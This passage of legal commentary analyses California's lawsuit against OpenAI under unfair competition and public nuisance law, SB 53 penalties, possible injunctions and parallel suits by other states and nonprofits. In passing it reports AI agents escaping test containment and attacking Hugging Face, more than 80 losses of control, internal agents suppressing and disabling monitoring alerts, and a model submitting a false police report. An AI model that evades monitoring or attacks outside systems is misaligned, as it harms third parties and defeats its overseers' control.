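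OpenAI's best response may be that legislators chose to impose disclosure duties in SB 53 rather than a general duty of care, so a judge should not use the word "unfair" to impose one. The California Supreme Court's ruling in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) makes that argument difficult. Under that ruling, a statute blocks a UCL claim only if it bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct, and failing to prohibit conduct does not count as permitting it. SB 53 does not permit careless testing, and its duties add to those in other laws.

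The UCL may also let some private plaintiffs enforce SB 53. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers use the UCL to enforce a federal banking law after Congress had repealed the right to sue under that law. By the same reasoning, a business that lost money because a developer broke SB 53 might seek an injunction or its money back, though not a penalty. The developer would reply that legislators reserved enforcement for the Attorney General, although SB 53's text reserves only the civil penalty.

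### Whether unsafe testing is a public nuisance

Typical public nuisances are polluted rivers and blocked roads. Under California law, the state would have to prove that:

- OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of a condition that harms health or interferes with the free use of property;
- the condition affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time;
- the interference is substantial;
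- the interference is unreasonable, meaning that its harm outweighs the social value of the conduct.

Causation is the easiest element to prove, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack. It is harder to prove that enough people were affected. Hugging Face is one company, and a series of break-ins at different organisations may be a series of private wrongs. In the complaint, Bonta describes a danger to any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection. Nearly everyone in California uses such products or services, but most of them have faced only a risk. Courts can stop a nuisance before it does harm, but they want evidence that the harm is likely and not merely possible. More than 80 losses of control would be useful evidence if enough of them reached outside systems.

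California courts have extended nuisance law before. In 2014 a trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to deal with lead paint in homes, even though they had sold or promoted it decades earlier and had no control over the houses. An appeals court upheld their liability in *People v. ConAgra* (2017) because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The court limited the order to homes built before 1951, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

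Oklahoma's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in 2021, when it reversed a trial judge's order that Johnson & Johnson pay $465 million over the opioid crisis. It held that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product, partly because a manufacturer can't control what happens to its product after the sale. The justices also feared that a broader rule would have no obvious limit. That same year, a California trial judge ruled for several opioid makers because local governments had not shown that the companies' marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions.

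The case against OpenAI is easier for the state than the lead paint or opioid cases in one respect. OpenAI was itself running the models that attacked Hugging Face and had not sold them, so it cannot argue, as the drug maker did, that somebody else controlled the product when it did harm. This looks more like a case against a chemical plant with a leaking tank than one against a shop selling paint. The state can also use OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, to show that the company knew of the danger.

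The Oklahoma court's concern about limits is harder to answer. Any company that connects insecure software to the internet puts strangers' computers at some risk, and if that risk were enough to make a nuisance, the state could sue much of the software industry. A judge could avoid this by limiting the ruling to companies that knowingly run inadequately contained systems that can attack others.

### From $400,000 to billions

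According to IBTimes UK, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the judge treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, two defendants would owe:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

This is less than half of SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. With annualised revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI takes in this amount in about four minutes.

Other ways of counting give very different totals. The table marks invented figures as assumptions.

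| What the judge counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading statement, however many people saw it | 20 (assumed) | $100,000 |
| A loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| A day on which a misleading statement stayed online | 200 (assumed) | $1 million |
| An agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| A Californian who saw a misleading statement | 1 million (assumed) | $5 billion |

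The UCL does not define a violation, so judges decide case by case what counts as one. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia salesmen, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person misled, rather than one for each lie. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), an appeals court upheld about $6.8 million in penalties that a judge had calculated by the day.

*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) shows how large the penalties can become. California had sued the company for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of surgical mesh. The trial judge counted how often the company had circulated misleading instructions and marketing in California, found about 275,000 violations and imposed $1,250 for each, nearly $344 million in total. An appeals court upheld this way of counting printed and online material but removed about $42 million in penalties for conversations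 with sales staff, because the state had not proved what the staff said.

That total covered violations of both the UCL and a separate false advertising law, which has its own $2,500 maximum. The caption in *People v. OpenAI* does not cite the false advertising law.

The mesh case suggests that the state could recover much more money from the deception claim than from a claim over the attack itself. The state would have to identify each misleading statement and show how widely OpenAI circulated it in California. A sentence in a technical report that 3,000 Californians opened would support far fewer violations than one on a page that every new ChatGPT user sees. The state would also have to prove that both defendants were responsible, and the nonprofit foundation could argue that it neither ran the tests nor wrote the statements.

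A judge who found a million violations wouldn't have to impose $5 billion, because the UCL sets only a maximum for each violation. The judge must consider factors such as the seriousness and duration of the misconduct, whether it was wilful and the defendant's wealth. The constitutional ban on excessive fines also applies. In the mesh case, the appeal court rejected an excessive-fines challenge, partly because Johnson & Johnson could easily afford to pay.

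A penalty under the UCL is therefore hard to predict. So is one under SB 53, which does not define a violation either, but SB 53's higher maximum makes a small number of violations more expensive than under the UCL. The UCL is a stronger threat than SB 53 against a false statement that reaches a huge audience, but a weaker one against a single serious failure inside a laboratory.

### What a court order could do

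The state's most useful remedy may be an injunction. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, whereas a judge in this case could order OpenAI to isolate its test environments, monitor its agents continuously or tell the state about later escapes. The UCL and nuisance claims also don't require that anyone has been hurt, whereas most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident do.

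| | SB 53's penalty clause | UCL | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be liable | Large frontier developers | Any business | Anyone |
| What the state must prove | One of four listed failures | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | A substantial and unreasonable interference with the public |
| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus restitution and disgorgement | The cost of removing the nuisance |
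| Court orders | None | Yes | Yes |

The state may be able to get a temporary order before trial. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a public body shows that it will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, the court presumes that continued violations would harm the public more than a temporary order would harm the defendant. The defendant can overcome this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. A temporary ban on all testing would probably cause such harm, but a requirement to monitor tests probably would not.

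OpenAI can argue that an injunction is unnecessary because it has already changed its practices. Courts do refuse to order a company to stop something it has stopped for good. After Florida made a court filing in September, Pusateri said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. But the pause is voluntary, so OpenAI can end it at any time. California can also point to a problem OpenAI disclosed in early October, more than two months after the attack became public. According to the Associated Press, the company had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

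A judge would also have to write an order that OpenAI could follow. An order to "test your models safely" would be too vague to enforce, while an order not to connect an unreleased model to the internet would be clear but might prevent harmless research. The judge could appoint an outside expert to help, though the parties would probably disagree about whom to choose. A company that intentionally violates a UCL injunction owes up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of continuing misconduct counts as a separate violation. A violation that continued all year would therefore bring a penalty of at most about $2.2 million, so the court's power to hold OpenAI and its managers in contempt would matter more than the penalty.

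The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. NPR describes the money sought as damages, but the caption does not mention damages and the UCL does not provide them. OpenAI's unreleased models were in testing and had no customers, so it is unclear what profit the attack produced. The state might instead claim the money OpenAI saved by not monitoring its agents properly, or some of what customers paid after reading misleading statements about safety. Either amount would be hard to calculate.

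### Vague duties, slow courts and one defendant

General law gives developers less warning of what it requires. A company can read SB 53 to learn what it must publish and by when, but it can't look up how much monitoring a test needs to avoid being "unfair" or a nuisance. A judge will decide that only after something has gone wrong. Anthropic objected in 2024 to officials judging a developer's precautions before a catastrophe, and a UCL case can have the same effect without a technical agency to advise the court. This problem is smaller for the deception claim, because a company doesn't need a regulation to know that it must describe its own testing accurately.

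Cases under general law can also take many years. Local officials filed the lead paint case in 2000 and settled it 19 years later. The mesh case took six years from complaint to the appeal court's decision. OpenAI released three models between June and September 2026, so its 2026 testing practices may be mostly of historical interest by the time an appeal court rules on them. A late filing under SB 53 should be quicker to prove, although no court case has yet shown how quickly this can be done.

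OpenAI's complaint about unequal treatment is partly fair. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their AI systems broke into places they should not have, and California has sued neither. That isn't a defence, because a company can't excuse its own violation by pointing to others'. But an injunction would bind only OpenAI, and its competitors could keep their existing testing practices unless the ruling persuaded them that they would be sued next. SB 53 has gaps, but it imposes the same duties on every large developer.

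The suit may also affect what companies are willing to disclose. Much of the complaint relies on OpenAI's own statements, and the figure of 80 comes from what the company told the Attorney General. Rivals could conclude that it is safer to say nothing. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by requiring some reports and penalising companies that fail to file them. The general laws impose no such duty, so they depend on information from special laws, whistleblowers or victims such as Hugging Face.

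### Lawsuits in other states

Attorneys general in states without frontier AI laws have also found grounds to sue. Florida's attorney general sued under the state's consumer protection statute and common law, the rules judges have developed through earlier cases. Florida seeks $10,000 per violation, four times the UCL's maximum. In September it also sought an order barring OpenAI from building new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times reported in mid-November that the judge had not yet ruled.

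Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but used the same outside lawyers, and that their filings share large identical passages. They mainly allege that ChatGPT has harmed users, including teenagers. According to Hindustan Times, they also want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

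These suits show that a state can ask for almost anything under general law, including orders stricter than any duty in SB 53, but a judge may not grant them. If judges in several states do, OpenAI could face different orders in different states, the same patchwork that companies complain about in AI statutes. Congress would also find these suits harder to stop than AI-specific laws. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would leave in place laws that apply to every business.

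### The nonprofits' request for a freeze

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same court to stop the development of more capable AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business.

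They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
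- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain.

The nonprofits use many of the executives' own warnings as evidence. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2025 put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite incidents at more than one company, including a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* quotes their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, who argues that the companies create a public nuisance by "knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk".

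The warnings may help prove that the companies knew of a danger, which mattered in the lead paint case. But an executive's estimate of what might happen one day is not evidence that a particular model is unsafe. It would also be perverse for the law to punish the executives who spoke most openly about risk and spare those who denied it.

Unlike the Attorney General, private parties have been able to sue under the UCL since 2004 only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. That may be enough, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the California Supreme Court accepted as a loss the staff time a doctors' group had spent responding to an insurer's policy,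 so long as the time wasn't spent preparing the lawsuit. A group that exists to campaign about AI might find it harder to show that it diverted resources from other work.

If a judge froze new models before trial, the nonprofits would also normally have to post a bond to compensate the companies in case the order turned out to be wrong. Public bodies are exempt. A freeze could cost the defendants billions of dollars, so the nonprofits might not be able to afford a bond for even a small fraction of those losses.

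The request itself is a larger problem. A judge would have to decide what "more capable" means for models that improve at some tasks and get worse at others. A model that followed instructions more reliably would probably be both safer and more capable, and the freeze could prevent its release. California courts can also decline relief under the UCL if it would require them to take over a regulator's work or settle complex economic policy. Supervising five companies' research would come close to both. California's own lawsuit has a better chance, because a judge can order one company to contain and monitor its tests without deciding whether the industry should exist in its present form.

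By mid-November no court had ruled on either case. Bot Mutiny also mentions a lawsuit, first reported by CBS News, that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If that suit and the nonprofits' suit both succeeded, each company could be liable both for agreeing with its rivals to slow down and for refusing to stop.
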